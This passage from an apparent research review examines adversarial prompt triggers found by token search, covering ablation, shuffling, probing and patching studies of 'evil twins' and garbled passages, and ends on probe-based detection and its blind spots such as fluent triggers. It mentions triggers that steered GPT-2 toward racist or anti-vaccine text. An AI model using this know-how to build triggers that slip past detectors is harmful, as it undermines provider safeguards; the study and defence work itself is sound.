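1. Divide the inputs into three parts before searching. Use one part for the search, one for choosing between triggers, and one only for the final score. Wallace and colleagues found their question-answering triggers on 2,000 examples held out from the training data and scored them on a separate set.
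2. Run the search several times at each length, with different starting tokens and batches, and report every run. If different strings reach similar scores, an explanation shouldn't depend on the particular tokens in one of them. If every run fails, that is still only weak evidence that no trigger of that length exists.
3. Score at least 100 random strings of the same length, drawn from the tokens that the search could use, without known glitch tokens. Their average shows what any interruption to the input does. The search also had the advantage of picking the best of many strings, so choose the best random string on the second part of the data and score it on the third. If the trigger contains the desired answer, score that answer alone as well.
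4. Type the trigger into other models as text, so that each one divides it into tokens in its own way. Include at least one model with a different vocabulary and different training data, because success on a larger version of the same model is weak evidence of anything general.
5. Repeat the baselines on every model. Where the weights are available, search for a trigger on that model too, and report how much of its gain over the baseline the borrowed trigger achieves. If a second model's answers helped to choose or shorten the trigger, use a third to measure transfer.
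6. Give the uncertainty. A success rate of 50% on 100 inputs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and on 1,000 inputs about 3. Many of the differences between models in this literature are smaller than the first figure.

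## Taking a trigger apart token by token

Success rates and transfer tests measure a trigger as a whole. To find out which tokens cause its effect, researchers edit the string, run the model again and compare the outputs, a test they call an ablation. The four common edits are deleting a token, replacing it, shuffling the tokens, and inserting a token from the trigger into other text.

### What each edit can show

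Deleting a token tests whether the trigger works without it. If the output stays the same, the remaining tokens are enough to produce it, but the deleted token may still have an influence. Suppose a trigger contains "guitarist" and "soundtrack", and either word is enough to make the model write about music. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both would seem useless if tokens were only removed one at a time, although deleting both would stop the trigger from working. A token can also matter only in combination with another. "New" has little to do with geography by itself, but deleting it from "New York" could make the model write about England instead.

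Replacing a token keeps the trigger's length and the position of every other token the same. But the new token has its own effects, so a bad result may mean that the old token was necessary or that the new one is disruptive. Trying many replacements helps to distinguish these explanations.

Shuffling a trigger's tokens tests whether their order matters, but it also splits words that consist of several tokens and, in a ten-token trigger, changes the last token nine times out of ten. Inserting a token into another text tests whether its effect depends on its neighbours. Any insertion disturbs a text, so the result needs to be compared with those of other insertions.

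The search chose the trigger because it had a lower loss than the nearby strings it tried, so almost any change, including all four of these edits, is likely to make it worse, whatever the edited token means to the model. Natural prompts aren't tuned this way, so the search alone may explain why an edit does more damage to a trigger than to a natural prompt.

### Ten-token triggers for Pythia

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues made all four edits. They had Pythia-1.4B continue stretches of Wikipedia text and dropped continuations that closely matched the real article, since the model might have memorised those. For each of the roughly 5,000 left, they searched for up to 150 steps for a ten-token trigger that reproduced it exactly. The search succeeded for 2,473, so their results describe only the half for which triggers were easier to find. The continuations averaged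 9.4 tokens.

They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This solves the "guitarist" and "soundtrack" problem, because once one word is deleted, the other becomes necessary. The procedure can still miss a pair of tokens that can be deleted together but not separately.

Of these triggers, 60% could lose at least one token, and those lost 1.9 on average. Across all the triggers, only about 11% of tokens were removable. For the larger Pythia-6.9B, 73.2% of triggers could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average, though the researchers had only 208 triggers for that model.

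Rakotonirina and colleagues call the removable tokens fillers and attribute them to the search having to fill ten positions even when eight would be enough. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 32.9% of the fillers and 24.5% of the tokens that had to stay. Typical fillers included "also", "they" and "th", while "filmmaker", "guitarist" and "premiered" were typical of the rest.

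The researchers used an insertion test to check whether tokens that are fillers in triggers are also fillers in other text. They inserted three random tokens into the original Wikipedia prompts, choosing either from tokens that were always removable in the triggers or from tokens that never were. They compared the continuations before and after using BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.40 with the always-removable tokens and 0.37 with the others. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so whether a token is a filler seems to depend mostly on the surrounding tokens.

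The last token was almost never removable, which Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute to its influence on the first word of the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the triggers never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But the pair formed by the trigger's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. In 11.1% of cases, the search found a trigger with the same last token as the original prompt.

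### Replacing and reordering the tokens

For the replacement test, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried each of the Pile's 10,000 most frequent tokens in every position of the shortened triggers. Most replacements changed the continuation almost completely, but in every position except the last, a noticeable share had no effect. Tokens that the four authors had marked as important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 35 for unimportant tokens.

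Some replacements changed the output to match the meaning of the new word. The trigger "cake implies Norman meaning LOVE journalism indicated" produced "by the use of the word 'love' in the title." Replacing "LOVE" with "radical" changed "love" in the output to "radical". In another trigger, replacing "Dad" with "meal" changed the output from the need to protect "his family" to the need to protect "his food".

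To see how typical this was, the researchers took the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, and compared meanings using a separate set of word vectors. The replacement token was closer to the new word than to the old one in 55% of cases, while the original token was closer to the new word in only 37%. This gap supports the idea that the trigger's parts have their own meanings. But 55% is only slightly better than the 50% an unrelated token would probably score, and the test leaves out about 97% of replacements.

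When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, the average BLEU score fell to 0.02. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.05. They had expected shuffling to do little harm in that case, because the other tokens seemed to act as loose keywords.

Shuffling may damage a trigger by breaking up words and short phrases. When two neighbouring tokens in a trigger also occurred together in the Pile, the trigger had them in the more common order 61.5% of the time. That preference is modest, and most neighbouring pairs never occur in the Pile, so this can't explain much of the damage.

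### Labelling one trigger

One of the printed triggers begins with "Scott Brock )", followed by the marker that separates documents in Pythia's training text, and then "Magazine ε finaleuntil Lisa put". The model continues it with "the finishing touches on the cover." Only the first two labels in this table come from a deletion test, and the others are guesses based on meaning.

| Token | Removable? | Likely role |
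|---|---|---|
| Scott | Yes | Filler |
| Brock | Yes | Filler |
| ) | No | Unclear |
| document marker | No | Unclear |
| Magazine | No | Keyword, linked to "cover" |
| ε | No | Unclear |
| finale | No | Keyword, perhaps linked to "finishing" |
| until | No | Introduces "Lisa put" |
| Lisa | No | Subject of "put" |
| put | No | Last token, begins "put the finishing touches on" |

The last three tokens form an ordinary English fragment, and "Magazine" fits the subject. But a reader guessing the fillers would be unlikely to choose the name "Scott Brock" over a stray bracket and a Greek letter.

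Replacing tokens gives firmer evidence of what they do than guessing. "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" makes the model write "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the researchers replaced "creditors" with an empty pair of brackets, Anne decided "to take a break from her work and go for a walk", as one would expect if "creditors" were a keyword. But when they kept "creditors" and replaced "Anne" with "Im", the output no longer mentioned debts either, and the painting went to "a wealthy collector". So the effect of "creditors" depends on a name that has no obvious connection with debt.

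### The same edits on natural prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues also edited the original Wikipedia prompts. Over 99% of them could lose tokens without any change to the continuation, and they lost 21.9 of their 38.6 tokens on average. One prompt ended with "citing the "popular adventure book", attempted the first", which the model continued with "ascent of the north face of Mount Everest." After deletions and one replacement, the ending had become "adventure regression first", and the continuation was still the same. (These are only the ends of longer prompts, so the earlier text may have helped.)

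The last token was again by far the hardest to remove, and shuffling the shortened prompts again reduced BLEU to 0.02. This is good evidence that natural prompts, like triggers, contain fillers and a dominant last token. The natural prompts had far more removable tokens, but they were also almost four times as long.

The most typical deletions from the Wikipedia prompts were common function words such as "the" and "of". But *DiffuMask* (2026), which studies how to shorten prompts for practical tasks, found that in samples from three datasets, the deleted words had nearly the same mix of parts of speech as the full prompts. Which tokens can be deleted depends partly on whether the shortened prompt has to work for a task or preserve an exact continuation.

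Melamed and colleagues suspected that only a few of the tokens in their evil twins mattered. To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a symbol for an unknown token and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. The replacements generally changed the outputs more for the twins than for natural prompts, and on Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 almost every replacement in the twins had an effect.

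KL divergence picks up changes that an exact match misses. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an edit to the prompt changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that always picks the most likely token still writes the same word, but the KL divergence is about 0.08. A token classed as filler in the first study could therefore have counted as influential in the other. Rakotonirina and colleagues also note that they tried thousands of replacements, while the other study used a single unknown-token symbol. That symbol is unusual in a prompt and may itself have caused some of the measured change.

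### Why results on word order disagree

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compared *AutoPrompt* triggers with handwritten prompts on RoBERTa-large. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with examples from the CB and MNLI datasets. On CB, shuffling a ten-token trigger lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling the handwritten prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. The researchers concluded that triggers rely more on word order than handwritten prompts do.

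The handwritten prompt in this comparison had no words, only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma placed around the two sentences and the blank. The researchers had also trained the model's weights on 200 examples using this prompt, whereas the trigger had to work on an unchanged model. The trained model still reached 94.6% accuracy on CB with all three punctuation marks deleted, so it hardly needed a prompt for that dataset. The comparison is therefore not evidence that ordinary wording is more robust than a trigger.

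On MNLI, the trigger scored only 37.7%, and shuffling reduced this to 34.3%. Random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the trigger had little accuracy above chance to lose.

Other studies used different tasks and measures, as the table shows.

| Study | Model and task | Effect of shuffling a trigger | Comparison with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, sentence pairs in CB | Accuracy falls from 68.3% to 54.2% | The trained model loses much less |
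| Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) | BERT-base, facts | Accuracy falls from 50.1% to 11.5% | Not tested |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues (2024) | Pythia-1.4B, exact continuations | BLEU falls to 0.02 | Falls to 0.02 as well |
| Melamed and colleagues | Pythia, whole output distribution | Smaller change in KL | Natural prompts more sensitive in nearly every pair |
| Melamed and colleagues | Mistral-7B, whole output distribution | Larger change in KL | Natural prompts more sensitive in 25% of pairs |

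The two results for Pythia are compatible. Once BLEU has fallen to 0.02 for both kinds of prompt, it can't show which kind shuffling affected more, but KL divergence still can. A weak trigger may also seem robust to shuffling. Melamed and colleagues started their Pythia searches from arbitrary tokens, which produced worse twins in their tests on Vicuna. If a twin captures only part of the natural prompt's effect, shuffling it may just turn one vague output into another.

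The starting point of the search doesn't explain all the differences between models. For Vicuna and Gemma, Melamed and colleagues started searches from both arbitrary tokens and GPT-4's guess at the prompt. On Vicuna, the natural prompt was more sensitive to token order than its twin in 52% of cases with the arbitrary start and 39% with GPT-4's guess. The share may have fallen because fragments of a fluent guess made the twins depend more on order. On Gemma, the share rose from 63% with the arbitrary start to 84% with GPT-4's guess.

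Token order clearly matters for fact retrieval. After shuffling, triggers kept 23% of their accuracy on BERT-base, 32% on GPT-2 medium and 36% on T5-large. BERT-base's accuracy fell to 11.5%, well below the 26.9% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Some of these triggers are close to sentences, such as "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in", which goes between a person and a place, so they may depend on order for the same reason ordinary sentences do.

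The same study found that deleting the last token did the most damage to BERT's triggers. In these prompts, the last trigger token comes just before the blank that the model has to fill. When Ishibashi and colleagues put the blank in front of the trigger instead, the last token was no more important than the others. Its importance therefore seems to depend on its being just before the blank, even though BERT reads the text on both sides.

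### Garbled passages that models can use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest claim that such strings have meaning. Their strings are garbled versions of whole passages. The search starts with the words of a passage in random order, with some exclamation marks added. It then swaps tokens to make several models as likely as possible to recover the original passage $S$ when asked to translate the string:

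$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $x$ is a candidate string, $M$ is one of the models and $t$ is one of the instructions asking for a translation.

Duan and colleagues tested the strings by giving models a garbled passage followed by a question in plain English. One set of passages contained invented facts, such as a new initiative by a company that doesn't exist, so that no model could answer from memory. The other set came from 100 easy maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

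| Questions and models | Original passage | Shuffled words | Garbled passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths, search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths, other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The questions about invented facts are fairly easy to answer from isolated words. For example, the model can answer a question about which company launched a certain initiative just by finding a company name. The maths problems require the model to connect each number with the right object, and accuracy on them fell much further.

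The shuffled strings contain every word of the passage, but the garbled strings from the search led to about twice as many correct maths answers. The search must therefore have added something useful beyond the keywords, either through new tokens or a better order.

Duan and colleagues also compared their garbled strings with passages cut down to their most influential tokens. The garbled strings did much better, but this comparison is less informative. One problem mentions a "seastar with 14 arms". The answer presumably needs the number 14, which the garbled string keeps but the shortened passage printed in the paper omits.

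### Learning from garbled instructions

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and answers in ordinary language. GPT-4o then compared each model's replies with those of the same model fine-tuned on the natural instructions. The version trained on garbled instructions won 49.78% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. Two equally good versions would each score 50%, so garbling the instructions did almost no harm.

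The unchanged answers could explain much of this, because a model can learn what a helpful reply looks like without understanding the request. Duan and colleagues tested this by training models with empty instructions or random tokens. On a collection of benchmarks, Llama-3-8B averaged 55.7% after training on natural instructions, 54.7% on garbled ones, 51.6% on empty ones and 49.9% on random tokens. The garbled instructions helped, but the model achieved most of its score without any instructions. The gap between garbled and empty instructions was larger for Llama-3-70B, which averaged 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with empty ones.

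The researchers did not fine-tune a model on shuffled instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the garbling from that of the original words that survived it. They say that some of these words inevitably remain, and that results were much worse when the search excluded them.

### Do models filter out the noise?

Duan and colleagues argue that models understand garbled text by filtering out irrelevant tokens and working out how the remaining words fit together. To measure the importance of a token $x_i$, they deleted it and recorded how far the model's final-layer vector $h$ moved at the last position:

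$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert h(x_{1:n}) - h(x_{1:n} \setminus x_i) \right\rVert_2$$

On the garbled maths passages, deleting words from the original text generally moved the vector further than deleting other tokens. This fits the filtering account, but deleting one token at a time can miss combined effects, since twenty tokens that each have a small effect may have a large one together. If the model filters out the extra tokens, deleting them all at once should make little difference to its answers. Duan and colleagues print a few strings with the noise removed, such as "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", but report no accuracy for them. The low scores for shuffled words are a reason to doubt that the extra tokens are all noise, though those strings also differed in word order.

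There is better evidence that triggers are partly meaningful than that models filter them. "Creditors" leads to debts, "LOVE" leads to "love", and the last token usually joins the continuation as it would in ordinary text. In the 2023 study of fact retrieval, triggers closer in meaning to the handwritten prompts were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9. But that correlation is based on only six sets of triggers, found with different models, so it may partly reflect which models were better at the task.

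A stricter test of the idea would be to write a trigger by hand, with a suitable last token and a few keywords, and see whether it produces the intended continuation. The shuffling results suggest that such triggers would often fail, because a trigger shuffled with its last token fixed still has both elements and doesn't work. Rakotonirina and colleagues say they still can't characterise which tokens can be removed, or explain why changes before the last token have such a strong effect.

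## Comparing what triggers and natural prompts do inside the model

When a trigger and a natural prompt lead to the same output, the model may have produced it through the same internal computation or through different ones. If the computation is the same, the trigger is an unusual way of writing an ordinary request. If it differs, triggers may depend on parts of the network that ordinary text rarely uses.

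A language model is a stack of layers. At each token position $t$ it has a vector $h_t$, which starts out as the token's embedding, and layer $\ell$ adds two things to it:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(\ell)}$$

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as whether the prompt was a trigger. In an intervention, researchers change some of the activations and observe how the output changes.

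### Prompts for retrieving facts

Kervadec and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on two OPT models, using relations from the LAMA benchmark. The human prompts were paraphrases such as "belongs to the continent of", the triggers came from *AutoPrompt*, and the soft prompts came from OptiPrompt. Each trigger had five tokens and each soft prompt had five vectors, which was the average length of the human prompts. They ran each search from ten random starting points and kept only prompts with an accuracy of about 10% or more, which left 21 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger.

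| Measure | OPT-350m: human | OPT-350m: trigger | OPT-350m: soft | OPT-1.3b: human | OPT-1.3b: trigger | OPT-1.3b: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 600 | 40,900 | – | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Share of attention values that make up 90% of the total | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Output entropy | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

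The third row shows how widely the model spreads its attention, with lower figures meaning that it attends to fewer tokens. Attention was somewhat more concentrated for triggers on OPT-350m. On OPT-1.3b the difference was only two points, and individual prompts ranged from about 17% to 85% for both triggers and natural prompts, so there is little evidence of a difference in the larger model.

Output entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when the model is certain. Triggers lowered it, which Kervadec and colleagues informally call better calibration. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is right. Zhong and colleagues had found triggers that made BERT give the same answer for nearly every subject, and such triggers could also produce low entropy.

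### Which units the prompts activate

The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of units, each of which computes one number and counts as active when that number is above zero. Kervadec and colleagues counted a prompt as activating a unit if the unit was active for more than a fifth of the relation's subjects. They measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of units both activated by the number at least one activated. If two prompts activate 100 units each and share 30, the overlap is 30 out of 170, or 18%.

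Two prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66% on average, depending on the kind and the model, while prompts of different kinds overlapped by only 13% to 26%. The overlap between kinds tended to be higher on the larger model. This might mean that larger models process triggers more like ordinary text, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also trained probes to tell the kinds of prompt apart. They tested each probe on relations not seen in training, so it could not rely only on words about geography or sport. At every layer of both models, the probes scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they used very few units, with more than 99% of their weights at zero. Triggers were generally harder to tell from human prompts than from soft prompts, even though a search had produced both triggers and soft prompts.

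Shared wording is a more ordinary explanation for the overlap figures than separate routes. Paraphrases share words, and prompts that share words activate similar units. Among prompts of the same kind, pairs with more similar embeddings had more overlap in their units, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.89. Overlap is also a poor predictor of whether prompts of different kinds produce the same answer. Among human prompts, pairs with higher overlap agreed on the answer more often (a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66), but between human prompts and triggers the correlation was 0.01 on one model and 0.13 on the other. Many of the counted units may have nothing to do with choosing the answer.

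Kervadec and colleagues selected units that one kind of prompt activated often and the other two rarely, and kept those with a large gradient for the model's top answer. To find out what these units respond to, they ran Wikipedia text through the models and listed the tokens that activated the units most. On OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words like "why", "really" and "noticed", while those typical of triggers responded to programming terms such as "handler", "iterator" and "json". On OPT-1.3b, the trigger units responded to many more ordinary words, including "early" and "complex".

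Kervadec and colleagues tentatively concluded from this that triggers use a pathway of less language-like units, which arose as a side effect of training. The lists for triggers, however, come from only four units in each model. Looser thresholds that included more units gave similar results, which makes the small number less of a concern. But a large gradient shows only that a small change to a unit would affect the output, not that the trigger works through that unit. Kervadec and colleagues find it puzzling that units for code fragments should help a model name a continent, and they say it is an open question how the units contribute.

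### Influence scores for matched pairs

The triggers in that study were 14 to 17 points more accurate than the human prompts, so the two kinds often led to different answers, which may explain some of the difference in activations. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reduces this problem by comparing natural prompts with their evil twins, which a search had made as close as possible in effect. Melamed and colleagues used 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and a small model they had trained on children's stories. They discarded any twin whose KL divergence from its natural prompt was above 10, which left 2,043 of 5,000 for the story model.

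They first measured how much each token matters. The influence score of token $i$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the whole prompt $p$ and of the prompt without that token, $p_{-i}$:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

One natural prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its twin begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

| Rank | Natural prompt | Score | Twin | Score |
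|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full stop | 14.80 | full stop | 16.23 |
| 2 | Tom | 7.65 | Bee | 2.75 |
| 3 | played | 2.13 | dancers | 0.74 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.75 means that removing "Bee" makes the continuations the model writes after the whole twin about 16 times less probable on a typical sample. For the full stop, the factor is about 11 million. The full stop's score seems to measure a change in grammar more than a change in meaning. After a full stop the model starts a new sentence, but without one it probably has to finish the old sentence first, so almost any continuation it would have written becomes very unlikely.

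The twin also contains "Tom", but the name scores less than 0.74 there, compared with 7.65 in the natural prompt. A shared word therefore doesn't necessarily play the same role in both prompts. In a pair for Pythia-1.4B, however, the natural prompt is a request for a web address, and "URL" is the twin's second most influential token, with a score of 2.65.

Triggers and natural prompts each had one token with far more influence than the rest, which fits the finding by Rakotonirina and colleagues that both have fillers and a dominant last token. In base models, which have no extra training to follow instructions, punctuation was the largest group among the top-ranked tokens. Nouns were the largest group at the other ranks, even among tokens with little influence, so being a noun probably does little to make a token influential.

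### Rarer tokens and flatter frequencies

In ordinary text a few words, such as "the", account for a large share of all the tokens, and most words are rare. Melamed and colleagues measured how far this holds in triggers with normalised entropy, which divides the entropy of the token frequencies by the largest value it could have:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i}{\log V}$$

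Here $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of all the tokens in the prompts and $V$ is the number of different tokens. If four tokens each make up a quarter of the text, the result is 1. If one makes up 70% and the other three make up 10% each, it is 0.68.

For the story model, the natural prompts scored 0.71 and the twins 0.90. For Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.93. The researchers had the training text of both models and found that the twins' tokens were also rarer in it.

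Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search may favour rare tokens because the model has had little training on them, as with glitch tokens, and so their gradients may be stronger. A simpler possibility is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones. A string of random tokens would also have flat frequencies. Comparing the twins with random strings would show whether the search picks rare tokens more often than chance.

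### Telling the prompts apart, then removing the difference

The researchers next looked for differences in the activations. At every layer they took the vector at the prompt's last token and, for each of its numbers, or features, compared the average over natural prompts with the average over twins:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h^{\text{twin}}_{i,j}$$

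They trained a probe on the few features with the largest differences, and it separated twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. As a control, they trained probes to tell one set of natural prompts from another, which scored close to chance, as expected.

In a second control, probes used to distinguish natural prompts from random strings also scored close to chance. This is strange, because random strings are at least as unlike English as the twins, which probes can recognise. Taken at face value, the result means that the probes detect something specific to prompts found by search rather than gibberish in general. Someone should repeat this control before anyone relies much on it.

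In the early layers, the vector at the last position still depends heavily on the last token, so a probe that reads only that position can partly succeed by learning which tokens tend to end each kind of prompt. Pairing triggers with natural prompts that end in the same token would remove this clue.

Melamed and colleagues then tested whether the distinguishing features matter to the output. They set the top features to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the model's ten most likely next tokens. Because editing a trigger's tokens easily breaks it, they expected zeroing to disrupt the predictions more for the twins. In most layers of most models, though, the disruption was about the same for both kinds of prompt. It was also greater than the disruption from zeroing randomly chosen features, so the distinguishing features do matter for both.

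This counts against the idea that the most distinctive features form a separate route for triggers, but it doesn't rule it out, because setting a feature to zero is a crude edit. If the feature normally has a large value, the later layers may almost never receive a zero, and the damage may come from that unusual value rather than from the loss of any particular information. Replacing each feature with its average over the other kind of prompt would be a less disruptive test.

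### The path through the layers

Melamed and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two kinds of prompt partway through the model. This technique takes the vector at the last position after a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional distribution over next tokens. They computed the KL divergence between the provisional distributions of each natural prompt and its twin.

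In the instruction-tuned models, the pairs started out similar, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the pairs tended to differ more from the start but also converged late.

The late convergence is partly a result of the method, since the search looked for twins with similar outputs and the researchers discarded those that were too far off. The experiment also shows how late the match appears. The early difference between the two kinds of model may come from prompt formatting. Instruction-tuned models usually receive a fixed marker after the user's text. If the experiment included it, the last token was identical for both prompts, and these models' early layers would look alike whatever the prompts contained. The logit lens is also least dependable in early layers, whose vectors may not be in a form that the final step can use.

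Duan and colleagues report a similar convergence for their garbled passages. As the model processes a plain question after the passage, its vectors for the garbled and original versions become more alike, especially at words that relate to the question. They illustrate this with three examples and take it as a sign that the model works out the right order of the keywords once the question shows which information is relevant. But both inputs end in the same question, which would make the vectors more alike anyway. A garbled version of an unrelated passage, followed by the same question, would show how much of the effect comes from the question alone.

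### Does a trigger lie near its target text?

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a geometric explanation for why triggers work. A model's vectors for texts with related meanings tend to lie close together. A trigger might work because its vector lies among those of the text it is meant to produce, so the model continues as if it had read a meaningful sentence on that subject.

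They tested the idea on the smallest GPT-2 with three triggers: the 2019 trigger for racist text, one for flat-Earth claims and one for anti-vaccination claims. For each trigger and each of several groups of sentences, they averaged the final-layer vectors over all the tokens. They then compressed these averages with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors together. On average, the triggers lay closer to their target texts than to sentences on other subjects. This held for four distance measures, a range of UMAP settings and up to 250 dimensions.

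The triggers' own words could explain this. The flat-Earth trigger contains "earth" and "spherical", and the other contains "vaccinated", so an average over their tokens would probably lie near texts on those subjects even if the strings had no effect on the output. Both triggers were also close to sentences on the opposite side, and GPT-2 sometimes took that side when it continued the triggers. Closeness seems to depend more on the subject than on the claim the trigger was meant to produce.

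The hypothesis would be more convincing if distance predicted which triggers work best, or if ineffective strings with the same topical words lay further away. Subhash and colleagues tested neither, and they warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture. Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. *Talking Nonsense* found that gibberish prompts for a wide variety of targets cluster together in the model's representations. If each prompt lay near its target, the prompts should be as scattered as the targets. In the study of OPT models, the similarity between the embeddings of a trigger and a human prompt hardly predicted whether the two would give the same answer, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.18.

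### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that activations contain enough information to tell two things apart, but the model may not use that information. Triggers and natural prompts consist of different tokens, so their activations have to differ somewhere, and detecting that difference does not show that the model reaches the answer by a different method. Likewise, a request in French would presumably activate different units from the same request in English.

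*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives a clear example of a model failing to use information that a probe can read. The models had to judge which of two things causes the other, in cases where the true answer went against common sense. A probe could read the correct causal direction from the activations with at least 94% accuracy. Yet the models often gave confident wrong answers when they had to reply yes or no, though they were nearly always right when they could choose between two options labelled A and B.

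Researchers can test what the model uses through activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. In the usual version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher runs the model on a working prompt and on a damaged one, then repeats the damaged run with one activation copied from the working run. A score near 1 means that this activation alone is enough to restore the original effect.

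*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) is the closest recent study to a patching experiment on benign triggers. Its trigger is a number. A system message tells the model that it loves a number such as 087, and the model is then asked to name its favourite animal. The choice of number slightly shifts the probabilities of the animals. The prompts did not come from a search, and the sentence around the number is plain English, but the link between number and animal is as opaque as the link between many triggers and their effects.

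Velmurugan took pairs of three-digit numbers and copied the vector at the last position from one number's run (the donor) into the other's (the recipient). He then fitted the resulting score $z$ for each animal to the scores from the two unaltered runs:

$$z_{\text{patched}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{donor}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{recipient}} + \epsilon$$

If $\beta$ is near 1 and $\gamma$ near 0, the copied vector controls the answer. The table gives $\beta$ for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

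| Depth at which the vector was copied | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

The figures near the end of the model are bound to be high, because copying the last vector just before the output practically copies the answer. The two models differ sharply halfway through, where the copied vector already largely determines the output in the large model but has almost no effect in the small one. This pattern held for all 18 animals.

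Velmurugan also read the animal scores directly from the same vectors by applying the model's own final step, as in the logit lens. In both models, these scores reached half their final strength only about 72% to 74% of the way through. In the large model, then, the vector controlled the answer well before the answer could be read clearly this way. From the readout alone, the two models would seem to settle on an answer at about the same relative depth. Another geometric explanation, the similarity between the fixed output vectors for numbers and animals, predicted behaviour weakly in the small model (a correlation of 0.19) and more weakly in the large one (0.11).

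A researcher could run the same experiment on evil twins by copying the last-position vector from a natural prompt's run into its twin's run at each depth. If copying it at the middle layers or later left the output unchanged, the two vectors would be interchangeable there, even if a probe could easily tell them apart. If the output changed, the later layers would have to be combining the vector with information from the trigger's other tokens, which they can still attend to. None of the trigger studies described here ran this experiment.

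Copying activations at other positions is harder, because a trigger's fourth token, for example, has no counterpart in the natural prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the response fixed and copying activations within it. The paper changes a prompt and then copies activations at the response tokens its method marked as important, including line breaks and, in one of the two models, punctuation. This recovers about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the prompt's effect as copying activations at the same number of random tokens. The method doesn't need the two prompts to have matching tokens, so it should also work for triggers.

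### Using the differences to detect triggers

The limits of probing matter less for detection, which doesn't require an explanation. Melamed and colleagues suggest running a simple probe at a middle layer and alerting the model's provider when a prompt looks like the product of a search. This would add very little computation and could flag the prompt before the model has finished processing it. The tests on OPT are encouraging in one respect, since those probes worked on relations that were not in their training data.

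False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are triggers, and a probe catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. It will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Real users also paste in code, tables and error messages, and some of the units most typical of triggers in OPT-350m respond to programming terms. A probe trained with only tidy English as its natural examples may learn to flag all such pasted text.

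Perplexity already separates most triggers from human prompts without any training, so a probe has to catch triggers that perplexity misses. The evidence for probes is also limited to small models and a few search methods. Triggers from a search that produces fluent text could differ in both perplexity and activations, so a probe trained on garbled strings might miss them.

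## Why the search returns strings people cannot read

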